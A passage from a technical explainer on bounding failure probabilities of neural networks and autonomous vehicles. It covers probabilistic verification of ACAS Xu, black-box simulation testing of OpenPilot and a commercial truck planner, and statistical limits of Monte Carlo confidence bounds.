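The intervals come from CountingProVe, a randomised algorithm by the same team. It also cuts the box repeatedly, but after each cut it keeps only one side, chosen at random with equal probability. Each unsafe input therefore has probability $1/2^s$ of being in the box that remains after $s$ cuts. The algorithm counts the unsafe inputs in that box exactly and multiplies by $2^s$, which gives the right total on average. It tries to split the unsafe inputs evenly with each cut, because uneven splits make the result vary more.

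To get a lower bound, CountingProVe multiplies each estimate by $2^{-0.02}$, which lowers it slightly. The probability that the lowered estimate is still too high is less than $2^{-0.02}$, or 98.6%. Because this guarantee is very weak, the algorithm repeats the whole procedure 350 times and keeps the smallest result, which is too high only if all 350 are. The probability of that is below $2^{-7}$, or 0.8%. Doing the same for safe inputs gives an upper bound on the violation rate.

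These are confidence bounds, so they can be wrong. Marzari and colleagues put the confidence in each interval at 99% or more, but 99.2% applies to each end separately. The two 0.8% chances of error add up to 1.6%, which leaves 98.4% for the whole interval. The intervals are also too wide to be of much use for small violation rates. Another ACAS Xu property, φ₃, holds for all 45 networks, so the true violation rate is zero, but the upper bounds reported for five of them were between 2.26% and 2.88%.

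Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023) later cut the time for exact counting by about 80% on average in *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*. Their program, ProVe_SLR, processes many boxes in parallel and finished three ACAS Xu networks in 4.5 to 12.5 hours.

### Guaranteed bounds from branch and bound

Most uses don't need the exact count. A branch-and-bound method splits the box in the same way but keeps updating guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the failure probability, as ProbReach does for hybrid systems. Proving a box unsafe raises the lower bound and proving one safe reduces the upper bound, so the gap between them is the total probability of the boxes still undecided.

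The proofs come from bound propagation, which calculates a range for each neuron from the ranges of the neurons before it. Suppose a network has one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and computes $\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-0.5)$, and a negative output is unsafe. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so bound propagation puts the difference between −0.5 and 1. This range is too wide to prove the network safe because the calculation ignores that both terms depend on the same $x$. Splitting the input range at 0.5 gives tighter bounds. In the left half, the second term is always zero, so the output is between 0 and 0.5. In the right half, the first term is at least 0.5 and the second at most 0.5, so the output is at least 0. The output is therefore never negative in either half, which proves the network safe.

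Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, use a tighter form of bound propagation called CROWN and work on the most probable undecided boxes first. They used an ordinary desktop computer without a graphics processor to test property φ₂ on the three ACAS Xu networks for which ProVe_SLR had produced exact counts.

| ACAS Xu network | Bounds after 10 seconds | Bounds after 1 hour | Exact rate (ProVe_SLR) | Time for exact rate |
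|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17–2.92% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 4,9 | 0.00–3.31% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5,8 | 0.90–4.13% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

For two of these networks, the guaranteed upper bound after ten seconds was lower than the 99.9% confidence bound that a competing randomised method computed in about a minute.

The number of inputs seems to affect running time more than the number of neurons does. Boetius and colleagues also tested networks that predict a person's income from census data, to check whether the predictions treat men and women alike. Their method took less than 30 minutes with seven inputs but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight. With four inputs, a network of 10,000 neurons took about as long as one of ten. They warn that this may not hold for other tasks, since the larger networks were no better at this one and may have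 learned an equally simple decision boundary.

### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

Splitting the input space into boxes is infeasible for images. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and halving the range of every pixel once would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶.

The alternative is to split on the neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise, so it is linear in each case. If we know which case applies to every neuron, the whole network is linear, and the probability of an unsafe output is much easier to calculate. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and so 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of cases, but most of them never occur. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) reports an exact analysis of φ₂ that divided a dozen of these networks into about 114,000 to 680,000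 pieces each. The analysis took two to 18 hours per network, and for one further network it was unfinished after 48 hours.

Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, combine neuron splitting with branch and bound, so they only need to split the neurons that matter for the answer. They added a little random noise to images that a network classifies correctly and checked whether, with at least 95% probability, the network would still score the right label above one randomly chosen wrong label. In each test, they used 30 images per network and allowed two minutes per image.

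On MNIST networks with two layers of 256 neurons, BaB-prob settled the question for all 30 images, while the input-splitting method of Boetius and colleagues settled it for a third. With ten layers of 1,024 neurons, the better of BaB-prob's two variants settled 57%, compared with 7% for input splitting. On the largest network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 33% and zero. Input splitting did better on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, settling 92% of cases compared with BaB-prob's 48%.

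Wang and Tsiotras prove that their method gives correct bounds if it can calculate the probability of each branch exactly. In their experiments, they estimated each probability from 100,000 random samples, so the published answers are statistical, with confidence above 99.99% in more than 99.5% of the cases they settled. The test was lenient, however, because a network could pass even if it preferred the wrong label 5% of the time.

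### Cutting along the border

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) returns to splitting inputs but chooses the cuts more carefully. The inputs follow a normal distribution, and the "probabilistic hulls" are boxes aligned with that distribution, so each box's probability is easy to calculate. The method runs the network on random points in an undecided box and keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to the safety limit. It then fits a regression tree to these points. The tree is a simple statistical model that divides the box with a series of straight cuts, which tend to follow the border between safe and unsafe inputs. CROWN checks each resulting box. The random points only affect where the cuts go, so the bounds remain valid even when an unlucky sample makes them wider.

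On nine ACAS Xu networks, the intervals for the probability of a safe output were 0.015 to 0.076 wide after 47 to 386 seconds of parallel computation. ProbStar, an earlier method that tracks sets of inputs and their probabilities through the network, produced intervals 0.046 to 0.120 wide after 145 to 747 seconds, and it works only for ReLU networks.

Li and colleagues report that ordinary branch and bound timed out after two hours on all nine networks. This seems to contradict the results of Boetius and colleagues, but the two teams used different stopping rules. Li and colleagues required every method to continue until no undecided box had a probability above 10⁻⁵, and they recorded a timeout for any method that didn't reach that point, even if it had already produced useful bounds. Their version of branch and bound also always cut the longest side, whereas Boetius and colleagues estimated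 which cut would help most. The one-hour intervals of Boetius and colleagues are narrower, with widths of 0.002 to 0.006, although they are for uniformly distributed inputs and different networks.

The second test used a network that controls a landing rocket, with nine inputs and five layers of 20 neurons. If the rocket tilts to one side, the network has to steer it back. Li and colleagues tested four combinations of network and property and stopped at a coarser limit of 10⁻³ per box. The intervals were 0.08, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.65 wide. An interval 0.65 wide barely constrains the probability. ProbStar's intervals were wider in all four cases, ranging from 0.36 to 0.83.

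### Comparing the widths with a target

Suppose a network may fail in at most one decision in a billion (10⁻⁹). The narrowest ACAS Xu interval from Li and colleagues puts the failure probability of network 1,6 between zero and 0.0153. The upper end is about 15 million times the target, so the network could never fail or could fail far too often. The stopping rule alone makes a proof of 10⁻⁹ unlikely, because a single undecided box of probability 10⁻⁵ is ten thousand times the target.

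Smaller boxes would reduce the undecided probability, but slowly. If the undecided boxes are equal cubes along a border in five dimensions, halving their total probability means halving their width, which takes about 2⁴ = 16 times as many boxes. Reducing the total from 0.0153 to 10⁻⁹ takes about 24 halvings, and so roughly 10²⁹ times as many boxes. This estimate is pessimistic, because a border that runs only through very improbable inputs needs much less refinement.

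Showing that a network misses the target is much easier. For network 2,2, Li and colleagues proved in four minutes that at least 0.8% of outputs are unsafe under their input distribution, which rules out 10⁻⁹ whatever the upper bound is. The other easy case is a network with no unsafe inputs. Marzari and colleagues ran a standard yes-or-no verifier on ACAS Xu network 3,3 and proved in 74 seconds that it never violates φ₂. Its violation rate is therefore exactly zero, while CountingProVe had only narrowed it to between zero and 2.54%. The difficult networks are those with a few unsafe inputs, as most good but imperfect systems probably have.

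Even rounding errors need attention when a probability is as small as 10⁻⁹. Boetius and colleagues do not correct for them, but note that their method could be extended to do so.

### From one decision to a whole system

Even an exact violation rate is a different quantity from μ, the failure probability of the whole system. A network violates φ₂ when it rates "clear of conflict" as the worst option even though the intruder is far away and slow. That is poor advice, but it may only cause an unnecessary turn. A network that never violates φ₂ can still steer into another aircraft in an encounter that φ₂ doesn't cover.

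A collision results from a series of decisions, each of which changes the next input. One could bound the probability of at least one bad decision by adding the bounds for the separate decisions, but 100 decisions with a bound of 0.0153 each give a total of 1.53, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The sum would also require the distribution of inputs at each step, which depends on the network's earlier outputs. ACAS Xu is harder still to analyze because it switches between networks during an encounter. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports that earlier proofs for the complete loop covered only small sets of starting positions. It covers the full operating range by rounding the aircraft's states to a grid and working backwards from collisions. It found that the system can allow a collision, but this finding does not show how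 often that would happen.

Some methods bound the probability that a system fails over time. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) trains a second neural network as a certificate. In its simplest form, a certificate is a function that is never negative, is at least 1 in every failure state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. Its value at the starting state is an upper bound on the probability of ever failing. A solver checks these conditions for every possible state, and any counterexample is used to train the certificate further. The bound is guaranteed, but the solver needs a mathematical model of everything in the loop, including the aircraft, the sensors and the other pilot.

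Perception is harder to put into such a model. ACAS Xu takes five physical quantities as input, so an engineer can describe "a distant, slow intruder" with a few inequalities. Nobody has a formula for all camera images that contain a pedestrian. Wang and Tsiotras therefore test small amounts of noise around particular images, and their results don't extend to a pedestrian in a different coat or in fog.

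The last gap is that the exact violation rate of 0.15% for network 4,9 gives every input in the box equal weight, so the rate in real encounters could be far higher or lower. Branch and bound can handle more realistic input distributions as long as the probability of a box is easy to calculate, but someone has to obtain the distribution from flight data first.

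## Why testing from the outside is usually what remains

The proofs for ACAS Xu were possible because its networks are small and their weights are known. A self-driving car is far more complicated. Its makers may have every line of its code and still have no way to calculate μ from it, so they run the car in simulation and record what happens.

### What prevents the analysis of a whole vehicle

The most common obstacle to analyzing a system from the inside is its size. Corso and colleagues treat a network with millions or billions of parameters as a black box even if its weights are known, because methods that prove properties of small networks can't handle one that large. The Stanford AI Lab describes this as a trade-off in which the evaluator gives up formal guarantees but can test the large networks that real vehicles use.

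Many of these networks take camera images as input, and according to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), no established mathematical description exists for the images a system might receive. In a simulation, a rendering program draws the images, so a full analysis would have to include that program too.

The simulator is often as hard to analyse as the car. Corso and colleagues note that the simulator's internal state may be unavailable for technical or privacy reasons, in which case the evaluator sees only the result of each run.

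Manufacturers also want to protect their designs. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) argues that black-box testing lets a regulator or an outside company evaluate a car without learning how it works. The paper's method needs one number from each run, a score for how dangerous it was. The paper also argues that leaving the system intact has a technical advantage, because adding test connections between its components can change how it fails.

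Finally, whether a car meets a requirement such as "no collisions" depends partly on other road users. Norden and colleagues point out that other drivers can cause crashes that the car cannot avoid, so no proof could show that it is safe in every situation. The evaluator needs a probability of failure instead.

### Why road tests can't replace simulation

Road tests avoid the problem of modelling other drivers, but they put people at risk and take far too long. Norden and colleagues cite an estimate that demonstrating a self-driving car's safety would take hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers about 22 million miles a year, so 200 million miles would take about nine years. Developers would update the software many times in that period, and each update could change the failure probability.

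Simulation is much cheaper than road testing. Warner and colleagues did their 2,000 random runs of the commercial truck in 26 hours on a processor rented at $1.20 an hour, for a total of about $31. Norden and colleagues still consider road testing the gold standard, but recommend using it to confirm what simulation has found.

### Levels of access

An evaluator's options depend on the access that the simulator and the system allow. Each row in this table generally requires more access than the one before.

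| Access | Methods it permits |
|---|---|
| Run the system and see the result | Plain random simulation, black-box optimisation, the cross-entropy method, multilevel splitting |
| See the state at every step | Most reinforcement learning, state-dependent importance sampling |
| Reset the simulator to a chosen state | Path planning that branches from earlier runs |
| Obtain gradients | Gradient-based search and sampling |
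| Use a full mathematical model | Formal verification, guaranteed bounds |

The cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting estimate μ when failures are rare. Both can work with a single safety score per run.

Delecki and colleagues' method needs the second level because it chooses each disturbance according to the current state. Corso and colleagues describe how reinforcement learning can avoid this requirement by giving the learning algorithm the starting state and the disturbances so far. Together, these determine the current state if the simulator has no other randomness.

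Resetting the simulator to an earlier point in a run saves computation. If a run brings the car close to a pedestrian, the evaluator can return to that moment and try many continuations without simulating the approach again. This is not possible with some simulators, because they cannot restore an earlier state or replay a run exactly.

A gradient shows how the safety score would change if each disturbance changed slightly. The evaluator can use it to move directly towards more dangerous runs, but only if every calculation between the disturbance and the score is differentiable, including image rendering.

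### What a finite list of tests can prove

Suppose we test two cars on the same fixed list of one million simulated disturbance sequences. Car A never collides, and car B collides under every sequence except those on the list, so both cars pass every test. If the disturbances are continuous, the listed sequences have a total probability of zero, so the failure probability μ is 0 for car A and 1 for car B. Any method that calculates μ from the test results alone must give both cars the same answer, which is wrong by at least 0.5 for at least one of them.

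Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, call such pairs "fooling functions" and use them to prove limits on what any fixed set of measurements can reveal. *Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals Via Monte Carlo Sampling* (2012) constructs them for three widely used programs that calculate integrals. It records where each program samples a function, then builds a function that is zero at all those points but has a large integral. With the error tolerance set to 10⁻¹⁴, all three programs returned zero, and the actual error was 1.

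These programs choose some of their sampling points based on earlier results, but this didn't protect them, because a deterministic program always makes the same choices as long as every result is zero. A deterministic testing procedure likewise always makes the same choices as long as every result is "safe".

Car B is an extreme case, but milder versions are realistic. Norden and colleagues warn that reusing a small set of test scenarios often leads to overfitting, where a system does well on those scenarios without being safer elsewhere.

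A fixed list of runs can prove more if the evaluator knows something about the system. For example, the evaluator may know that changing every disturbance by at most 0.1 never changes the smallest gap between car and pedestrian by more than 0.5 metres. A run with a smallest gap of 1 metre then proves that all disturbance sequences less than 0.2 away from the one tested are safe too. But covering the whole space of disturbance sequences this way takes a huge number of runs.

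Novak (2014), in *Some Results on the Complexity of Numerical Integration*, gives an exact result for a similar problem. The task is to estimate the average of a function of $d$ inputs, each between 0 and 1, when the function's value never changes by more than the largest change in any input. With $n$ well-chosen points, where $n$ is a whole number to the power $d$, the smallest error that anyone can guarantee is

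$$\frac{d}{2d+2}\,n^{-1/d}$$

Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 25 points for one input, about 130 million for five, and about 10¹⁰¹⁹ for the 600 disturbance values of the crosswalk. The function that determines μ is even harder to integrate, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the failing region.

Random tests avoid this problem because nobody can know the list in advance. A car that fails almost everywhere will fail in the first random run, and one that fails half the time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten runs. Novak shows that the typical error of a random estimate is at most $1/\sqrt{n}$ in any number of dimensions, so 10,000 runs are enough for a typical error of 0.01 even with 600 disturbance values.

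As Krieg and Ullrich note, the disadvantage is that such error bounds hold only with a certain probability. Random runs don't give μ exactly either, since 10,000 safe runs in a row are possible for any μ below 1. But they let the evaluator state a limit on μ and the chance that the limit is wrong, which a fixed list cannot provide without further assumptions.

### How far partial knowledge of the system helps

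Black-box simulation has alternatives, especially for a car's own developers, who can verify some components, split the problem into parts or use gradients.

Even a component that uses a camera can sometimes be verified. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) verifies a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The paper replaces the camera with a generative model, a second network that produces a runway image from the aircraft's position and heading. Joining the two networks gives one network with only a few inputs, which existing methods can analyse together with the aircraft's motion.

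The resulting proof covers only images the generative model can produce. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) notes that designers of generative models usually want varied images, while a proof needs a narrow set of physically realistic ones. The image model also adds error at every step, so the set of positions the proof has to allow for can keep growing.

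Proofs about separate components don't necessarily combine into a proof about the car. A perception system and a planner can each meet their specifications, yet the car may still crash because the planner misuses the perception system's output.

Corso and colleagues describe a way to split the problem when a system has a learned perception component. The evaluator replaces this component with a simple substitute and runs two versions of the simulation, one with perception that is always right and one with perception that is as wrong as possible. At the crosswalk, some pedestrians would be safe even if the car never saw them, and others would be hit even if it saw them perfectly. Perception only matters in the remaining cases, so the evaluator can limit the computationally demanding image tests to those. Researchers have used this approach to find failures in an autonomous vehicle's perception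 network.

If the two substitutes are the best and worst cases, their failure probabilities also give a lower and an upper limit on μ. The upper limit is probably too loose to be useful, because a car with the worst possible perception would hit almost anyone in its path. Both probabilities would still have to be estimated.

Another approach deals with other road users one at a time. It learns how each could cause a collision, combines the results and uses the full simulation to correct for interactions between them. Corso and colleagues report that this approach found more failures in a complex driving scenario, but its purpose was to find failures rather than to estimate μ.

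Gradients have helped moderately. *RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) used differentiable simulation and rendering to predict failures and repair the systems that caused them. Compared with methods without gradients, it needed up to two times fewer iterations and found solutions for which the quantity it minimises was up to ten times lower. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) reports that gradients made its sampling more than twice as fast. Halving the number of runs is useful, but still leaves far too many when plain random simulation would need billions. Dawson and colleagues also provide a version without gradients for simulators that aren't differentiable.

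These methods can all improve a system or direct testing to the right places, but none has produced a value of μ for a complete commercial vehicle.

### OpenPilot in 2019

Norden and colleagues describe their test of OpenPilot as the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial driving system. OpenPilot is a highway driver-assistance system from Comma AI. At the time, more than 4,500 vehicles used it and had driven over 10 million miles with it.

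OpenPilot's source code was public, but running it in a simulator still took considerable work. Its neural networks came as compiled files for a particular type of processor. Its components also exchanged messages in no fixed order, so repeating a run could give a different result. The team wrote a substitute camera driver to feed in simulated images, synchronised the software with the simulator's clock and made the control components run in a fixed order.

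Each simulation ran OpenPilot for up to ten seconds on about 1 kilometre of highway with five other vehicles. The weather, the starting positions and speeds, and the other drivers' behaviour varied at random. The driver model came from earlier work that had checked it against recordings of real highway traffic. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision, the time left before two vehicles would hit each other, fell below 0.1 seconds.

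About one run in 10,000 failed. A ten-second run at roughly 20 metres per second covers 200 metres, so this is about one failure per 1,250 miles. The reference estimate came from about 160,000 random runs, which at this rate would include only about 16 failures, so its standard error is about a quarter of the estimate.

If this rate applied to real driving, OpenPilot's 10 million miles would have included about 8,000 such failures, but Norden and colleagues mention a lack of publicly discussed incidents. Two likely reasons for the difference are that real drivers can take over and that most cars with OpenPilot also had radar, which the simulator could not model. The conversion to miles also assumes that the car is always in traffic like that on the simulated highway. The rate therefore best describes an unsupervised, camera-only version of the 2019 software in that traffic.

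The failures fell into four groups, based on whether there was bright sun or rain and whether the vehicles' speeds were similar or very different. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera, and the perception system correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planner still relied too heavily on the estimated position, and OpenPilot accelerated into the other car. Norden and colleagues stress that testing either component alone would not have revealed this failure. They found it by testing the whole system as a black box, then used the public code to work out the cause.

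### A commercial truck in 2026

In a truck study published in July 2026, Warner and colleagues tested how a planner from Torc Robotics reacts when another vehicle cuts in. Their algorithms exchanged messages with the simulator and the planner, so the researchers didn't have to modify the planning software.

Much of the earlier research tested the Intelligent Driver Model, the simple formula that controls the car in the crosswalk example. In random simulations, that model crashed in 40.1% of runs, while the commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs. A method that easily finds failures in the simple model might therefore find none in a commercial product.

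Warner and colleagues tried two guided methods, each with 1,000 training runs. The first, adaptive stress testing, had a collision rate of 94.6%, which rose to 100% when they moved the cut-in point 5 metres closer or further away. But the collisions tended to follow a single pattern and relied on very unlikely sensor noise.

The second method, diffusion-based failure sampling, trains a generative model to produce dangerous noise. It repeatedly generates noise sequences, keeps the most dangerous 30% and retrains the model on them. Only nine of its 300 final runs ended in a collision, but these were more varied and much more probable under the assumed noise.

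The guided runs show that the planner can fail under the assumed noise, so μ is almost certainly above zero, but the results of the 2,000 random runs are consistent with a wide range of values. If μ were one in 10,000, for example, the truck would have an 82% chance of completing all 2,000 runs without a collision.

### What practitioners say

For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with engineers and other specialists at one long-established carmaker. Four practitioners proposed 12 questions about testing autonomous vehicles, and five rated them on a scale from 1 to 5. The two highest-rated questions, both at 4.4, were how end-to-end systems affect testing and how to argue that testing of these systems is complete. End-to-end systems learn to go from sensor data to driving decisions without the usual separate modules. The question of how to show that a simulation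 is realistic came next at 4.2, a difference of one point from one rater.

End-to-end systems leave engineers with fewer alternatives to black-box testing. If a car has no separate perception module, engineers cannot verify perception on its own or replace it with a substitute.

The researchers then selected 17 papers from an initial 1,389 and discussed them with 21 practitioners. Sixteen of the papers were mainly about generating dangerous scenarios. One used gradients from inside the driving system to alter individual pixels in its camera images. The practitioners doubted that a real camera would ever record such images. They were more positive about a method that uses braking distances and acceleration limits to calculate the hardest situations a car should still be able to handle. This method doesn't require access to the car's software.

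Practical limits also affected what they could adopt. Many of the company's scenarios were recordings of real drives that engineers could not freely modify, and its infrastructure could not yet run arbitrary simulations on a large scale.

Only one of the 17 papers set out to estimate a failure probability. It used subset simulation, which reaches rare failures through a series of increasingly dangerous near-failures. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques and that their main difficulty was the large number of dimensions in their scenarios.

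## What plain random simulation can and cannot establish

Plain random simulation, also called Monte Carlo simulation, is the most direct way to estimate μ. The evaluator draws the disturbances for every run from the disturbance model and counts the failures. Each kind of run therefore occurs about as often as in real operation.

### The estimate and its error

If $k$ of $N$ runs fail, the Monte Carlo estimate is the fraction that failed:

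$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{f(\tau_i)\ge\gamma\}=\frac{k}{N}$$

Each run contributes 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, so the estimate is right on average. The variance of one contribution is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, which is μ − μ², or μ(1 − μ). For independent runs the variances add up to Nμ(1 − μ), and dividing the sum by $N$ divides its variance by $N^2$:

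$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{N}$$

The relative standard error is the square root of this variance divided by μ:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{N\mu}}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{N\mu}}$$

The approximation holds when $\mu$ is small. Precision depends on the expected number of failures, $N\mu$. The relative standard error is 10% with 100 expected failures and 5% with 400. The crosswalk estimate of $\mu$, based on about 590 collisions, has a relative standard error of about 4%.

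To estimate a failure probability μ with a 10% relative error, the evaluator needs about 100/μ runs, which is 10⁷ when μ is 10⁻⁵. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule, stating that a probability near $10^{-r}$ requires $10^{r+2}$ samples.

The number of disturbances doesn't appear in these formulas, so the F-16 problem takes no more runs than the much smaller pendulum problem if μ is the same. The number of runs grows in proportion to 1/μ, so rarer failures require more runs.

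The error formula contains μ, which the evaluator doesn't know, so evaluators usually substitute $\hat\mu$. This is badly misleading when no run fails. In the 2,000 random runs of the commercial truck, for example, the estimate of μ and its estimated variance are both zero, as if the evaluator were certain that the truck never crashes.

### Runs without a failure

A confidence bound is more useful in this case. If the failure probability is μ, the chance that $N$ independent runs all pass is $(1-\mu)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the value of μ at which this chance is exactly 5%:

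$$(1-\mu)^N=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mu=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

The 3 in the bound 3/N comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. With 2,000 runs and no failures, the truck's μ is below 0.15%, or about one run in 670, with 95% confidence. With one failure, the bound would have been about 4.74/N, and with two, about 6.30/N.

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how many miles of road testing are needed to bound a self-driving car's failure rate. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. That would take 100 test cars about 12.5 years of non-stop driving. Reported injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so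 about 3.9 million miles without one would show the same for the injury rate.

Estimating a fatality rate takes more driving than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires observing (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same 100 cars.

According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, 50 million of them in the last three months. That is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock asked for, but their figure assumes no deaths. The news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell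 into the road and was hit by another vehicle. If that crash counts as a failure, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Clubic reports that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. These miles also come from a service already open to the public, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could demonstrate before release.

### One failure in a billion hours

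Civil aviation sets a much stricter target of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this is not excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many such systems.

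By the rule of 3/N, confirming 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. Faster simulation and parallel machines divide that figure:

| Machines | Simulation speed | Time for 3 billion simulated hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Real time | 342,000 years |
| 1 | 100 times real time | 3,420 years |
| 10,000 | Real time | 34 years |
| 10,000 | 100 times real time | 4 months |

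At the speed and price of the truck simulations, three billion runs would take 39 million processor hours and cost about $47 million. With 10,000 processors, they would finish in a little over five months. If every run passed, μ would be below 10⁻⁹ per run. The hourly failure rate would also depend on how often other vehicles cut in.

In the early 1990s, that many runs were infeasible. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, or one failure per 10¹⁰ hours on average. With 10,000 copies of the system tested at once, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years. They wanted a test that would reject a good system only 5% of the time and accept one ten times worse about 1% of the time. That test requires three failures, which would take an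 expected 342 years.

Butler and Finelli did consider testing faster than real time. If a program receives $K$ inputs per hour in operation and testing one input takes $R$ hours, the expected time to the first failure is

$$D=\frac{R\,K\,t}{P}$$

where $P$ is the permitted failure probability for a flight of $t$ hours. With ten inputs per second, each taking 0.1 seconds to test, $D$ is 1.14 million years. With one input per hour and the same testing time, it is only 31.7 years. But a flight controller needs at least ten inputs per second. They also expected engineers to use most of a computer's capacity, which leaves little room to run the software faster in a test.

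Computers have since become much faster and cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now run very long tests on emulators, which are programs that imitate the original hardware. Other doubts limit the confidence that a test can provide. The software that runs the tests may contain mistakes, and so may the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each run failed. If the oracle fails to detect one kind of collision, it will miss that kind in all three billion runs, and errors in the simulator are also repeated in every run.

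### What the confidence level refers to

The 95% is how often the procedure gives a correct bound, not the probability that μ is below the bound for the system tested. As Kalra and Paddock point out, once the data are collected, the interval either contains the true value or it doesn't.

When most of the systems tested are bad, a 95% confidence bound can be wrong for most of those that pass. Suppose a company tests 1,000 versions of a planner with 2,000 runs each. Ten versions never fail, and the other 990 have a failure probability of 0.2%. A bad version passes all its runs with probability 0.998²⁰⁰⁰, or 1.8%, so about 18 bad versions pass along with the ten good ones. All 28 get a 95% upper bound of 0.15% on their failure probability, which is wrong for the 18 bad ones. The procedure still meets its 95% guarantee, since its bound is wrong for only 18 of the 1,000 versions. But the bound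 is wrong for 64% of the versions that passed.

To say how likely a particular version is to be safe, the company needs to know what share of versions were safe before the test.

### When the bound stops being valid

The formula assumes independent runs. Suppose an evaluator spreads 2,000 runs over 100 machines and accidentally gives every machine the same random seed. All the machines then repeat the same 20 runs, so the correct upper bound is 13.9% ($1-0.05^{1/20}$) instead of 0.15%.

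Failures can also come in clusters, for instance when each run starts in the state where the last one ended and a sensor fault persists. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for this with a second unknown, the probability that a run fails if the previous run failed. Suppose this probability is 0.9 and 0.15% of all runs fail. Failures then come in clusters of ten on average, and the chance that 2,000 runs in a row all pass is 74%, compared with 5% if the runs were independent.

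The evaluator also has to decide in advance when to stop. Suppose the evaluator keeps running the same system, restarts the count after each failure, and stops at the first streak of 2,000 clean runs. A system with a failure probability μ of 0.15% takes about 12,700 runs on average to reach such a streak, and any system that can pass a run will eventually reach one. If the evaluator reports only the last 2,000 runs, the resulting 95% upper bound of 0.15% is wrong for every system with μ above 0.15%.

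Repairing the software after a failure makes the earlier runs hard to use for estimating the failure probability. For example, a system might have 1,000 separate faults, each causing a failure in one run out of 10,000, so that μ is about 10%. In 2,000 runs the developers encounter about 181 of the faults and repair each one perfectly. None of the faults still in the system appeared in those runs. If the developers therefore count them as 2,000 runs without a failure, they get an upper bound of 0.15%, but the 819 remaining faults give a failure probability of about 8%.

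Real repairs can introduce new faults, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can increase the failure rate. In their view, the only way to become confident in a repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure. To get a valid bound, the evaluator has to start a new set of runs after the last change. The same problem affects road miles. In May 2026, for example, Waymo paused its freeway service to fix how its cars dealt with construction sites, so its 271 million miles were not all driven by one unchanged system.

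### Why no number of clean runs proves μ = 0

No test, however large, can establish that a system never fails. Swamy (2008), *Algorithms for Probabilistically-Constrained Models of Risk-Averse Stochastic Optimization with Black-Box Distributions*, considers a coin with an unknown probability of heads, which is the same problem as a system with an unknown μ. No procedure with a fixed maximum number of tosses can distinguish a zero probability from a positive one while keeping its chance of error at or below a chosen level δ smaller than one half.

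The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a procedure uses at most $N$ runs. If μ = 0, every run passes, so after $N$ clean runs the procedure has to answer "zero" with probability at least 1 − δ. Now take a system whose μ is positive but so small that

$$(1-\mu)^N>\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

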